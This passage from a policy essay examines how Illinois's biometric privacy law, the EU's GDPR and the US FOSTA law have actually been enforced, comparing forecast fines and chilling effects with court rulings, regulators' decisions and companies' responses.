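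The amendment did not mention the hundreds of cases already in court. Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* reports that at least three federal trial courts and several state courts refused to apply it to those cases. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, disagreed in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, which came to $7.5 million at $5,000 a scan. Under Illinois law, a change that affects only the remedy applies to pending cases, and the judges noted that lawmakers had edited the section on damages but not the section on companies' duties. Clay can now recover at most $5,000 for those scans.

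State courts do not have to follow that decision, because it is only a federal court's prediction of how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, note that some cases may now be too small for federal court, since federal judges can hear certain class actions only if more than $5 million is at stake. A plaintiff whose case moves to state court for that reason could then ask a state judge to count every scan. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore also point out that the amendment sets no limit for other duties, such as publishing a deletion schedule or keeping data secure.

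New class actions fell 65 percent in 2025, to 150, according to a Duane Morris count reported by Legal Newsline. The legal news service Lexology separately counted a 59 percent drop after the amendment, but lawyers told Lexology in *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) that other things had slowed the suits too. One may be that most large employers had got their forms signed by then.

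Companies can still face very large damages in cases with millions of potential plaintiffs, however violations are counted. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports the most that Apple could owe over its Photos app, which groups pictures by the faces in them. The total is $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. Apple had won an earlier case about face and fingerprint unlocking because the data stayed on customers' own devices and outside its control. It made a similar argument in the Photos suit, but in September 2026 a judge refused to end the case. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports the judge's view that encrypted data in Apple's cloud still counts as Apple's, but the judge also removed one of the three groups of plaintiffs.

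### The case for letting people sue

Defenders of the act can point to what companies did after they were sued. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million, after a judge doubted that its first offer of $550 million was enough. The next year it shut down its face recognition system and deleted the faceprints of more than a billion people. It gave broader reasons, including public concern and unclear rules, but the Illinois suit had made the system expensive. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of photos copied from the internet, settled with the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling access to most private companies in the United States. The act also shapes legal advice in ways a privacy advocate would likely support. Duffy and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises employers, tell clients to map what biometric data they hold, check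 that vendors delete it, and consider dropping scanners whose benefits don't justify the trouble.

Some companies have kept products out of Illinois instead. Sony has never sold its new robot dog, which recognises its owners' faces, in the state, although it could presumably have asked buyers to sign a release.

The strongest objection is that much of the money seems to have gone to people who had lost nothing, and to their lawyers. Business groups told the Illinois Supreme Court that no plaintiff had alleged a data breach or identity theft in more than 1,700 cases since 2019. But the act was supposed to prevent thefts, so its supporters would also expect an absence of thefts. Without a comparison to a similar state that had no such law, the figure can't show whether the act prevented harm.

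Like prosecutors, private plaintiffs choose their targets, and they choose based on how much a case will pay. An employer with a biometric time clock and no consent forms is easy to sue, because its own records show who scanned and how often. Lawyers' interests can also differ from their clients'. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed*, reports that in July a federal appeals court threw out a separate class settlement with Clearview, saying its main purpose was to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment later.

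Texas's biometric law also requires consent, but only the attorney general can enforce it, as with California's SB 53. The law has existed in its present form since 2009, and no attorney general sued anyone under it until 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and, a few months later, Google. Meta paid $1.4 billion in 2024, and Google agreed the next year to pay $1.375 billion in a deal that also covered other privacy claims. Enforcement took longer to begin in Texas than in Illinois, but the payments were larger than any under the Illinois act, and restaurant chains were not sued over their time clocks. The money went to the state, whereas Illinois Facebook users who filed a claim got about $400 each.

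## The GDPR and the use of maximum fines

Under Illinois's biometric law, courts multiply a set amount by the number of violations. The EU's GDPR sets only a maximum fine, and regulators choose the amount. That maximum is very high, and eight years of fines show how often regulators come close to it.

The GDPR covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to use this data. It must also explain what it does with the data, keep it secure, and meet extra conditions before sending it outside the EU. Lawmakers adopted the regulation in April 2016 and gave everyone until 25 May 2018 to comply. Britain kept almost the same rules after leaving the EU.

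### The ceiling and the lead regulator

For the more serious violations of the GDPR, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The old British limit was £500,000 (Ropes & Gray, *ICO goes myth busting*, 2017). The EU's AI Act of 2024 copies the GDPR's design, with a top ceiling of 7 percent.

Under the "whichever is higher" rule, a bakery with sales of €300,000 a year faces a maximum fine of €20 million, about 67 times its sales. But the regulation also requires every fine to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Regulators must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted deliberately or carelessly, its past record, its cooperation, and any profit it made from the violation. They can also reprimand a company or order it to change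 without fining it.

In 2023 the national regulators agreed on common guidelines for calculating fines. For the most serious violations, the calculation starts at between 20 and 100 percent of the ceiling. If the company's turnover is no more than €2 million, regulators may then reduce the starting amount to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of that figure. The bakery's fine would therefore start between €8,000 and €80,000, which could still hurt the business but is far below the €20 million ceiling.

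Each EU country has its own regulator, and a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the one where it has its European headquarters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is this lead regulator for Meta, Google, TikTok and many others. The lead regulator investigates and drafts a decision, and regulators in other countries have four weeks to object. If the lead regulator rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators, settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds vote. The lead regulator must follow the result.

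### Forecasts from 2016 to 2018

Some forecasters assumed that regulators would impose the maximum fine. In October 2016 the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, warned that British businesses could face £122 billion in penalties if data breaches continued at their 2015 rate. The figure makes sense only if nearly every company that had a breach paid close to the maximum.

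Others scaled up old fines. SecureWorld (2017) reported an analysis by the security firm NCC Group, which found that Britain's fines from the previous year would have been 79 times higher under the GDPR. NCC Group calculated what share of the old limit each company had paid and applied that share to the new limit. The telecoms company TalkTalk had paid £400,000 after a breach, which was 80 percent of the old limit. The new limit was 4 percent of its turnover, and 80 percent of that was about £59 million.

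In a 2017 survey of 900 business leaders by the software company Veritas, nearly a fifth feared that breaking the GDPR could put their companies out of business.

Elizabeth Denham, Britain's information commissioner, would set the country's fines. In *GDPR*, a post of August 2017, she denied that the law would stop dentists ringing patients to remind them of appointments. She also said it was nonsense to forecast fines by scaling up old penalties. Her office had closed about 17,300 cases in the previous year and fined the organisation in 16 of them. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK watchdog seeks to quell fears about heavy fines under the GDPR*, she called it "scaremongering" to suggest that regulators would make examples of firms for minor infringements or that maximum fines would be routine. Later that month her office added in *GDPR is an evolution in data protection, not a burdensome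 revolution* (2017) that some of the misinformation seemed "commercially driven". This was a fair criticism, since Veritas and NCC Group both sold services to worried companies.

Denham could speak only for Britain. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2018) noted that she called fines a last resort, although the EU's regulators had jointly adopted guidelines in October 2017 against treating them that way. This difference gave some reason to expect that Britain would be more lenient than its neighbours.

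### Google, British Airways and Marriott

In February 2019 the European Data Protection Board reported that regulators in eleven countries had imposed about €56 million in fines during the GDPR's first nine months. Google accounted for €50 million of that. Regulators were known to have issued 91 fines by late January.

France's regulator had fined Google that January for making information about how it used people's data hard to find and for failing to get valid consent to personalised advertising. Ireland's regulator did not lead the case because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions. The fine was the largest so far, but it was only about 0.05 percent of Google's turnover, or roughly an eightieth of the maximum.

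Six months later, the forecasts seemed about to come true in Britain. On consecutive days in July 2019, Denham's office announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million, or 1.5 percent of its turnover, and the hotel group Marriott £99 million. Hackers had diverted the details of more than 400,000 of the airline's customers and staff. In the Marriott case, hackers had spent four years inside the reservation system of Starwood, a chain that Marriott bought in 2016, and gained access to 339 million guest records.

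In October 2020 the ICO cut the two fines to £20 million and £18.4 million. The pandemic accounted for only £4 million of each reduction, though many people attribute the cuts to it. The ICO had first used an unpublished internal table that tied penalties to turnover. After British Airways objected, the ICO dropped the table and started again from £30 million for the airline. It took off a fifth because the airline had acted quickly and cooperated, then another £4 million because of the pandemic.

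So a version of the scaled-up forecast did appear in a regulator's plans, and it lasted until a well-funded company contested it. A small firm facing a proportionate version of the proposal might not have fought as hard. Denham's assurance has otherwise held up well in Britain. Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn* puts all British fines under the GDPR since 2018 at £65 million, about 0.05% of the £122 billion forecast.

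### How other regulators overruled Ireland

GDPR fines in the EU totalled less than €300 million up to January 2021, then exceeded €1 billion in every year that followed. Ireland imposed most of these fines by value, often reluctantly.

| Case | Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
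| Facebook, legal ground for personalised advertising (2023) | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (2023) | No fine | €1.2 billion |

In the Facebook case, regulators disagreed about the law as well as the fine. Ireland had accepted the company's argument that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users and so needed no separate consent. Other regulators objected, and the board rejected the argument. In Meta's transfer case, Ireland thought an order to stop the transfers was enough and that adding a fine would be disproportionate. The board required a fine and told Ireland to start its calculation at no less than 20 percent of the legal maximum.

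Meta's worldwide turnover in 2022 was about $117 billion, or roughly €111 billion, so the legal maximum of 4 percent was about €4.4 billion. The €1.2 billion fine was about 1.1 percent of turnover and a little over a quarter of the maximum. It is still the largest GDPR fine, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026).

Companies that chose Ireland for their European headquarters because its regulator was restrained had predicted that regulator's behavior reasonably. But other European regulators overrode it, using the GDPR's procedure for resolving such disagreements. Under American laws, it is usually private plaintiffs who defeat expectations of lenient enforcement. Ireland's regulator also sued the European Data Protection Board for ordering it to open a new investigation into Meta, and an EU court dismissed the case in January 2025.

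### The transfer rules, read literally

The GDPR is applied most literally in its rules on sending data abroad. Data may go to a country whose protections the European Commission has approved. Otherwise the sender needs a safeguard, usually a standard contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval of personal data transfers to American companies in the Privacy Shield programme. It found that American intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data and that Europeans had no adequate way to complain. Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts, but only if the data received protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. Because a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency, a literal reading of the ruling put many ordinary uses of American cloud services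 in doubt.

Regulators applied the GDPR's limits on data transfers strictly. In 2022 the Austrian, French and Italian authorities found that websites had broken the law by using Google Analytics, a common tool for counting visitors, because it sent visitors' data to the United States. They did not require proof that any US agency had looked at the data. The Meta fine followed in 2023, and in 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States.

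In May 2025 Ireland fined TikTok €530 million because staff in China could open European users' data remotely. TikTok had to prove that the data was safe, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China* quotes the regulator's reasoning that it had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines* reports that TikTok is appealing.

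Most forecasters in 2016 and 2017 had imagined a hacked customer database. The heaviest fines instead punished a routine business practice that involved no data theft, so the forecasters were too alarmed about the typical case and misjudged what would lead to the largest fines.

Meta warned investors in February 2022 that without a new legal arrangement it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe. That did not happen, because the Commission approved a replacement for Privacy Shield in July 2023, two months after the fine and before Meta had to stop its transfers. For transfers to the United States, the literal reading was enforced, but a political agreement between governments then limited its effect. No such agreement covers TikTok's transfers to China.

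### How close fines come to the ceiling

The large fines look different when set against the size of the companies. These shares are approximate.

| Company | Regulator and year | Fine | Share of worldwide turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | France, 2019 | €50 million | 0.05% |
| British Airways | Britain, 2020 | £20 million | 0.16% |
| Amazon | Luxembourg, 2021 (since cancelled) | €746 million | 0.2% |
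| WhatsApp (owned by Facebook) | Ireland, 2021 | €225 million | 0.3% |
| Meta | Ireland, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% |

CMS, a law firm, had counted 2,685 published fines worth about €6.11 billion by March 2026. The average was €2.28 million, but a few very large fines pull it up, and Ireland issued nine of the ten largest. Many regulators do not publish their fines, so the true number is much higher. GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025* gives the European Data Protection Board's figures of 2,161 fines and €1.145 billion for that year alone. Without TikTok's €530 million fine, the 2025 average was about €285,000.

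The best-known maximum fines under the GDPR went to Clearview AI, a small face search company. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined it €20 million, the most they could, because 4 percent of its turnover was less than that. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that the GDPR applies to it, and did not comply. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023. Regulators will evidently use their full fining power against a company that ignores them and whose core business they consider unlawful, though Clearview shows no sign of paying.

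A fine's size also depends on whose turnover the regulator uses. In October 2026 Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, fined the advertising company Xandr about €8.5 million for its handling of data from the dating app Grindr. Microsoft has owned Xandr since 2022, and 4 percent of Microsoft's turnover would be more than €8 billion. But the regulator used Xandr's own turnover, which made the maximum €20 million, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*. The fine was more than 40 percent of that maximum, a far larger share than Meta's.

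Courts have also begun to cut fines. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over personalised advertising. In March 2026 the country's Administrative Court cancelled the fine, because the EU's Court of Justice had since ruled that regulators may fine a company only if it acted deliberately or carelessly, and nobody had examined whether Amazon had. The CNPD (2026) stressed that the court agreed with its main findings and that Amazon had already changed its practices. It must now reconsider the case and decide whether Amazon was negligent. The case does not clearly support either side of the 2017 predictions, because the regulator sought a record fine and got the change in behaviour it had ordered, but has so far collected no money.

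CMS finds that fines against private individuals remain common, especially in Spain, and usually concern home security cameras that film a neighbour or the street. Hotels and restaurants often pay fines for the same mistake. People were right to fear that the law would reach ordinary individuals, but these fines are small, so the fear of ruin was mostly wrong.

### What companies did before anyone fined them

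On the day the GDPR took effect, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers. No regulator is known to have fined an American newspaper over a European visitor. Several studies have tried to measure how common this kind of reaction was.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared as the GDPR came into force, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The economists then modelled a market in which nobody can tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so losing many small new apps also means losing a few future hits. In that model, the benefit users get from apps eventually falls by about a third.

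The timing is suggestive because the exits came before any regulator had issued a large fine. But the Play Store serves the whole world, so the study had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. Google was also removing low-quality apps in those years. An app can leave because it was collecting data unlawfully, because the paperwork cost more than the app earned, or because its developer feared a fine for something legal. Only the last is a chilling effect in the strict sense, and the numbers don't show how many apps left for each reason.

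Studies with a comparison group find smaller but substantial effects. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital for young technology firms in the EU and the United States. In their 2018 version, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to American ones, and the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent. They looked only at the law's first months, when investors knew least about how regulators would behave. Mert Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider and found that EU firms stored 26 percent less data and processed 15 percent less than comparable American firms. Storing less personal data was one of the law's aims, so that result is partly a success.

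*Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, is the most useful study for judging predictions. It tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, which made the market 17 percent more concentrated. Both overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, though the change lasted in advertising, the field that regulators watched most closely.

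Companies seem to have prepared for the worst-case reading, then relaxed when no wave of fines arrived. This supports the charitable view that people learn what officials actually pursue. But this happened too late for an app developer who had already quit, and perhaps for small suppliers who lost their customers for six months.

### The complaint that enforcement is too weak

For most of these eight years, privacy campaigners have complained that enforcement is too weak and slow, the opposite of what companies feared in 2017. Ireland opened an inquiry into the dating app Tinder in January 2020, and the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an €11 million fine on 13 November 2026. The Xandr fine began with a complaint filed in 2020 by noyb, a campaign group founded by Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose case ended Privacy Shield. Six years later, noyb celebrated the fine in *Privacy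 win* (2026).

In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Regulators imposed fines in about 1.3 percent of cases from 2018 to 2023, according to their own statistics. Ireland can collect a fine only after a court confirms it, so appeals are delaying collection of most of the €4.04 billion in fines it has imposed.

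Ireland has since sped up. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* records that the Commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead regulator in 2025, up 43 percent from 2024. But new cases of all kinds rose 45 percent. Lawmakers have responded with a separate EU regulation that will set deadlines for cross-border investigations from April 2027.

Private lawsuits have not filled the gap in enforcement as they did in Illinois. The GDPR lets people claim compensation, but in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that claimants must have suffered some damage, however slight, beyond the violation itself. Six Flags had argued for the same rule in the Illinois Supreme Court and lost. CMS finds that regulators still matter far more than private claims in most countries. Leaving enforcement mainly to officials kept the GDPR from producing anything like White Castle's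 $17 billion exposure, but it has also meant slow cases for people with genuine grievances.

### Proposals to amend the GDPR

Businesses now complain more about paperwork, cookie banners and uncertainty over what the law covers than about ruinous fines. When the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it predicted that replacing many national laws with one would save businesses €2.3 billion a year. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the package to save €5 billion by 2029. None of the main proposals would lower the 4 percent ceiling on fines.

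The most disputed change was to the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's text, information that some organisations could trace to a person would not necessarily count as personal data for others that hold it, which would exempt some companies from the law when they handle that information. The Commission also wanted to make it easier to train AI models on personal data.

EU governments settled their position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they kept the existing definition, as the regulators had urged. They accepted new rules for AI training, with safeguards, and listed purposes, such as measuring their audience, for which websites would no longer need consent for cookies. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that campaigners call the AI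 provision a blanket permission. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, describes companies that find the process too slow.

The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position, and negotiations with the governments cannot begin until it does. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split within the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, had paused the Parliament's talks.

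## FOSTA and the harm a law can do without being enforced

FOSTA, the 2018 American law against online sex trafficking, is a better test than the GDPR of whether a law can do harm without being enforced. Some developers withdrew their apps before any regulator had issued a large GDPR fine, but regulators went on to issue thousands of fines, so those developers may have guessed right. Federal prosecutors barely used FOSTA's new offence in the first years, yet Craigslist closed its personals section because of the law before the president had signed it.

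### What the law changed

FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, made it a federal felony to own, manage or operate an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or 25 years if the operator promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking.

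Sex trafficking was already a separate federal crime, covering adults forced, defrauded or coerced into selling sex and any child who sells it. The new offence doesn't require coercion or the involvement of a child, so it also applies to websites used by adults who chose the work. Congress did not define "promote", "facilitate" or "prostitution". "Facilitate" ordinarily means "make easier", and a forum where sex workers warn each other about violent clients arguably makes their work easier.

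FOSTA also removed part of the immunity that Section 230 gives websites for what their users post. Section 230 had never blocked federal criminal charges, but it did block many civil suits and state prosecutions. In 2016 a federal appeals court relied on it to reject a suit by three women who said traffickers had advertised them on Backpage, a classified-ad site, when they were minors. FOSTA lets victims sue a platform if its conduct violates the federal trafficking law, and it lets state prosecutors charge a platform for conduct that would violate either that law or the new felony.

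### What each side predicted

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a co-sponsor, said that websites that knowingly profited from trafficking "must face repercussions in the courtroom". In response to critics, he told the Senate that the bill was not aimed at sites that spread safety information, because an operator had to intend to facilitate prostitution.

*FOSTA in Legal Context* (Albert, Armbruster and colleagues, 2021) cites several warnings from the months before the vote. The American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that the wording could cover sex workers who had no connection to trafficking, and even the steps they took to avoid violence. Sex workers expected to lose the online spaces where they screened clients. The Justice Department also wrote to Congress that an earlier version of the offence could reach local deals between consenting adults, in which it saw "a minimal federal interest".

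In December 2017, Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, asked whether the offence would cover a blog post in favour of decriminalising sex work, or reviews of a strip club where some employees also sold sex. She predicted that website operators would treat such material as "too risky to handle" because nobody could tell them whether the offence covered it. She did not claim that prosecutors would bring such cases.

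### Why Craigslist closed its personal ads

Congress passed FOSTA on 21 March 2018. Two days later the classified-ad site Craigslist took down all its personal ads, including the non-sexual categories. MPR News' *Online crackdown of sex trafficking ads chills untargeted speech* (2018) reproduces the company's explanation: "We can't take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services." Fortune (2018) noted that owners of such sites could face prison even if other people were the ones misusing them. But nobody could yet have charged Craigslist with the new offence when it closed the ads, because President Trump did not sign the bill until 11 April and the Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law for conduct that came before it.

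The decision makes sense as arithmetic. Suppose a section of a website is worth *V* to the company each year, a legal case over it would cost *L*, and the chance of a case in any year is *p*. The company does better to close the section when the expected cost of keeping it open, *p* × *L*, exceeds *V*, which happens when *p* is greater than *V* ÷ *L*. The table uses invented figures for a section worth $200,000 a year.

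| What a case would cost the company | Yearly chance above which closing is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $2 million, for a successful defence | 1 in 10 |
| $100 million, for a conviction and the lost business that follows | 1 in 500 |
| $1 billion, for the loss of the whole company | 1 in 5,000 |

A company may therefore close the section even if its lawyers think prosecution is very unlikely. Craigslist did not charge for personal ads, so *V* was probably small, while a conviction would have threatened the rest of the site. The table also leaves out prison, and an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The company could have screened the ads instead, but closing the section would still have been cheaper if screening had cost more than the section was worth.

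This calculation leaves out the people who used the section. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, advertised on Craigslist until the company also closed its therapeutic services section and took down his ads. He said he lost clients, but Craigslist had no reason to consider his loss, and he could hardly sue a private company for declining to carry his ads.

The same figures show why the damage may not appear in court records. If 100 such websites each had a 1 in 500 chance of facing a case in a given year and all stayed open, there would be about an 18 percent chance of even one case that year. If they all closed, there would be no cases. Either way, someone counting prosecutions would probably conclude that the law had done nothing.

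Concern for its reputation may also have influenced Craigslist's decision in 2018. In 2009 a federal court in Illinois ruled that Section 230 protected the company from a suit over its adult ads, but it removed its "adult" section the next year anyway, under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. It was evidently willing to withdraw for the sake of its reputation even when the law protected it. But in 2018 Craigslist blamed the bill, and the timing fits that explanation.

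### What prosecutors did with the new offence

FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to find out what victims had received under the new offence. Representative Sheila Jackson Lee, who proposed the requirement, wanted to know whether the law worked.

According to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled websites in the online sex trade. Only one used the aggravated form of the new offence. In that case, prosecutors in Texas charged Wilhan Martono in June 2020. He owned CityXGuide, a site that had grown after Backpage closed. A House committee had named CityXGuide as a target before the law passed, so Martono was the kind of defendant its supporters had in mind. He pleaded guilty in 2021. Prosecutors in Oklahoma had charged someone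 with the basic offence in 2019, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count.

By March 2021 no court had ordered compensation for a victim under the new provisions. One person had sued for $26 million, and a court dismissed the case.

Officials told GAO the number was low because the law was new and applied only to conduct after April 2018, and because prosecutors had already done well with older laws. One of these, the Travel Act, makes it a crime to use something like a website or a phone to promote a business that breaks state prostitution laws. Prosecutors usually combined it with money laundering charges. Albert and colleagues point to another possible reason, which is the Justice Department's argument in the Backpage case that the words "of another person" require proof that the defendant meant to further a specific act of prostitution. That reading would make the new offence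 harder to prove than the Travel Act offence.

The officials also said that the department pursued sites promoting prostitution when it also saw signs of trafficking. Blumenthal's reading implied this restraint, and GAO's list contains no case against a safety forum or an advocacy group. By the end of 2020, the ACLU's fear that prosecutors would use the law against people unconnected to trafficking had not come true. Blumenthal's promise of repercussions in the courtroom had not come true either, except in Martono's case.

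### The seizure of Backpage

Federal agents seized Backpage, the largest marketplace for commercial sex in the United States, on 6 April 2018. Trump signed FOSTA five days later. Many operators then closed or moved their servers and web addresses abroad, mainly to European countries where prostitution is legal. Buyers and sellers scattered across smaller sites, and no single site replaced Backpage. GAO concluded that it could not attribute these changes specifically to the seizure or to the law.

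The seizure of Backpage makes it hard for both supporters and critics of FOSTA to separate the law's effects from those of the seizure. On the day FOSTA was signed, Representative Ann Wagner, the bill's original sponsor, said that revenue from online sex ads had fallen 87 percent in 60 days. Prosecutors had seized Backpage during those 60 days without using the new law.

Critics say that FOSTA made sex work more dangerous. Albert and colleagues report that workers lost cheap advertising and lists of violent clients, and that some went back to finding customers on the street. They first wrote their analysis for Hacking//Hustling, a collective led by sex workers, and much of their evidence is testimony. It credibly describes what people went through in 2018. However, the seizure of Backpage, the cheap site that asked for no identification, probably explains much of the lost income, rather than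 FOSTA.

Backpage's closure also hurt police investigations. A 2019 FBI document said that agents had become much less able to find victims and traffickers. They had known how the site worked, and it had generally answered legal requests, whereas requests for evidence held abroad can take months or years. The FBI attributed the decline to the seizure of Backpage, but any law that pushes websites out of the country would have a similar effect.

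Some of FOSTA's effects can be separated from the seizure of Backpage. Craigslist closed its personal ads two weeks before it. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for sexual freedom and sex workers' rights, censored its own publications. A group whose board included Alex Andrews, an organiser of sex workers, dropped a planned tool for reporting violent clients. None of the three was competing with Backpage for sex advertising in 2018, and all three named FOSTA as their reason. The harm Llansó predicted therefore happened without enforcement, although nobody has a reliable count of how many lawful services closed.

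### A narrow reading, five years later

Albert and colleagues thought that FOSTA had changed platforms' immunity much less than news reports suggested. A victim who sues still has to show that the platform's own conduct broke the trafficking law, and a state prosecutor apparently has to prove a violation of both state and federal law. Section 230 had not been the main obstacle to state cases. A 2012 Northeastern University study found that only 17 percent of the state trafficking investigations it reviewed led to a trafficking charge, mostly because of problems such as victims' distrust of the police. Before FOSTA, courts had dismissed only one federal trafficking suit because of Section 230. In the weeks between the bill's passage and its signing, two judges let suits against Backpage proceed because of evidence that the company had helped write the ads.

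The new felony worried them more. They thought its wording could make a vast amount of speech criminal, and was so unclear that they couldn't predict what a prosecutor would have to prove.

Woodhull, Andrews, Koszyk, Human Rights Watch and the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, sued in June 2018 to have the law struck down. A trial judge dismissed the case that year because he thought the law did not threaten them. To get a hearing, they had to argue that the felony might cover what they did, and in 2020 an appeals court agreed that it might. Andrews ran a website, Rate That Rescue, where sex workers shared information about things like payment services, and the judges thought this was arguably illegal even on a narrow reading of the law. The ruling let the lawsuit continue, but it would also have given a cautious website owner more reason to worry.

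The D.C. Circuit did not interpret the felony until July 2023, when it upheld FOSTA in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. USA*. It read "promote or facilitate" as aiding and abetting, the ordinary crime of deliberately helping someone else commit an offence. Under that reading, running a site to recruit sex workers or find customers for them is illegal, but general advocacy, safety advice to sex workers and archiving old web pages are not. The judges accepted that "facilitate" could have a broader meaning, but that would have raised serious constitutional doubts. Two weeks earlier, in a case about an immigration law, the Supreme Court had also described facilitation as another name for aiding and abetting.

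Blumenthal had therefore described the law's reach fairly accurately in 2018. The trial judge adopted much the same reading in March 2022, but operators waited more than five years for an appeals court to confirm it. In *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA* (2023), the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, the lead plaintiff, welcomed the court's rejection of many of the applications that had caused it to sue. EFF, which represented the plaintiffs, found that the ruling left hard cases open, such as whether someone could give a list of safe clients to a particular sex worker or host the website of a business known to sell sex. A post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It* (2023), said that surviving the challenge did not make FOSTA a good law.

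A narrower reading of the law makes a case less likely, but it does not bring back what a website lost by closing. In the earlier example, suppose the ruling cut the yearly chance of a $100 million case from 1 in 400 to 1 in 2,000. The expected yearly cost would fall from $250,000 to $50,000, well below the $200,000 the section was once worth. But its users have spent five years elsewhere. If a reopened section would bring in only $40,000 a year and need new staff and software, the company will leave it closed. A judge in another region may also disagree with the D.C. Circuit, whose rulings bind only the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

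Craigslist said in 2018 that it hoped to bring the personal ads back some day. In July 2023, EFF described such spaces as still closed and wrote that the major platforms had shown no willingness to take risks for sex workers. Once a court narrowed the DMCA, printer makers' rivals could sell cartridges again and had an obvious profit motive to do so. A company has no such incentive to restore a free service that it had half wanted to drop anyway.

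### Suits against platforms

Civil suits were a more realistic danger than prosecution. By 2023 victims had sued Reddit, Twitter, the messaging app Kik and the pornography company MindGeek under the trafficking law. One plaintiff sued Craigslist. FOSTA's change to Section 230 also applied to conduct before 2018, so closing the ads could not protect Craigslist from suits over old ones.

In these cases, some judges held that a victim could win by showing that the platform should have known about the trafficking, while others required actual knowledge. The first view would have been dangerous for any large site, because a site with millions of users arguably should always have known of some trafficking. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit required actual knowledge in the Reddit case, which parents and victims had brought over sexual images of children. The judges held that Reddit would lose its immunity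 only if its own conduct had violated the criminal trafficking law, and that merely failing to remove enough of the images was not a violation.

In August 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed a suit against Salesforce, which had sold Backpage customer-management software. The court did not need FOSTA to allow the suit, because it held that the claim did not treat Salesforce as a publisher. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit against the dating app Grindr by a man who had used it at 15 and met four adults who raped him, because he had not shown that Grindr knowingly took part in trafficking. Victims have thus gained less from the law than its supporters promised, and the platforms that stayed open have mostly defended themselves successfully.

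Prosecutors also did not use the new offence against Backpage's executives. In November 2023, an Arizona jury convicted three of them under the laws prosecutors had relied on from the start.

### The Take It Down Act

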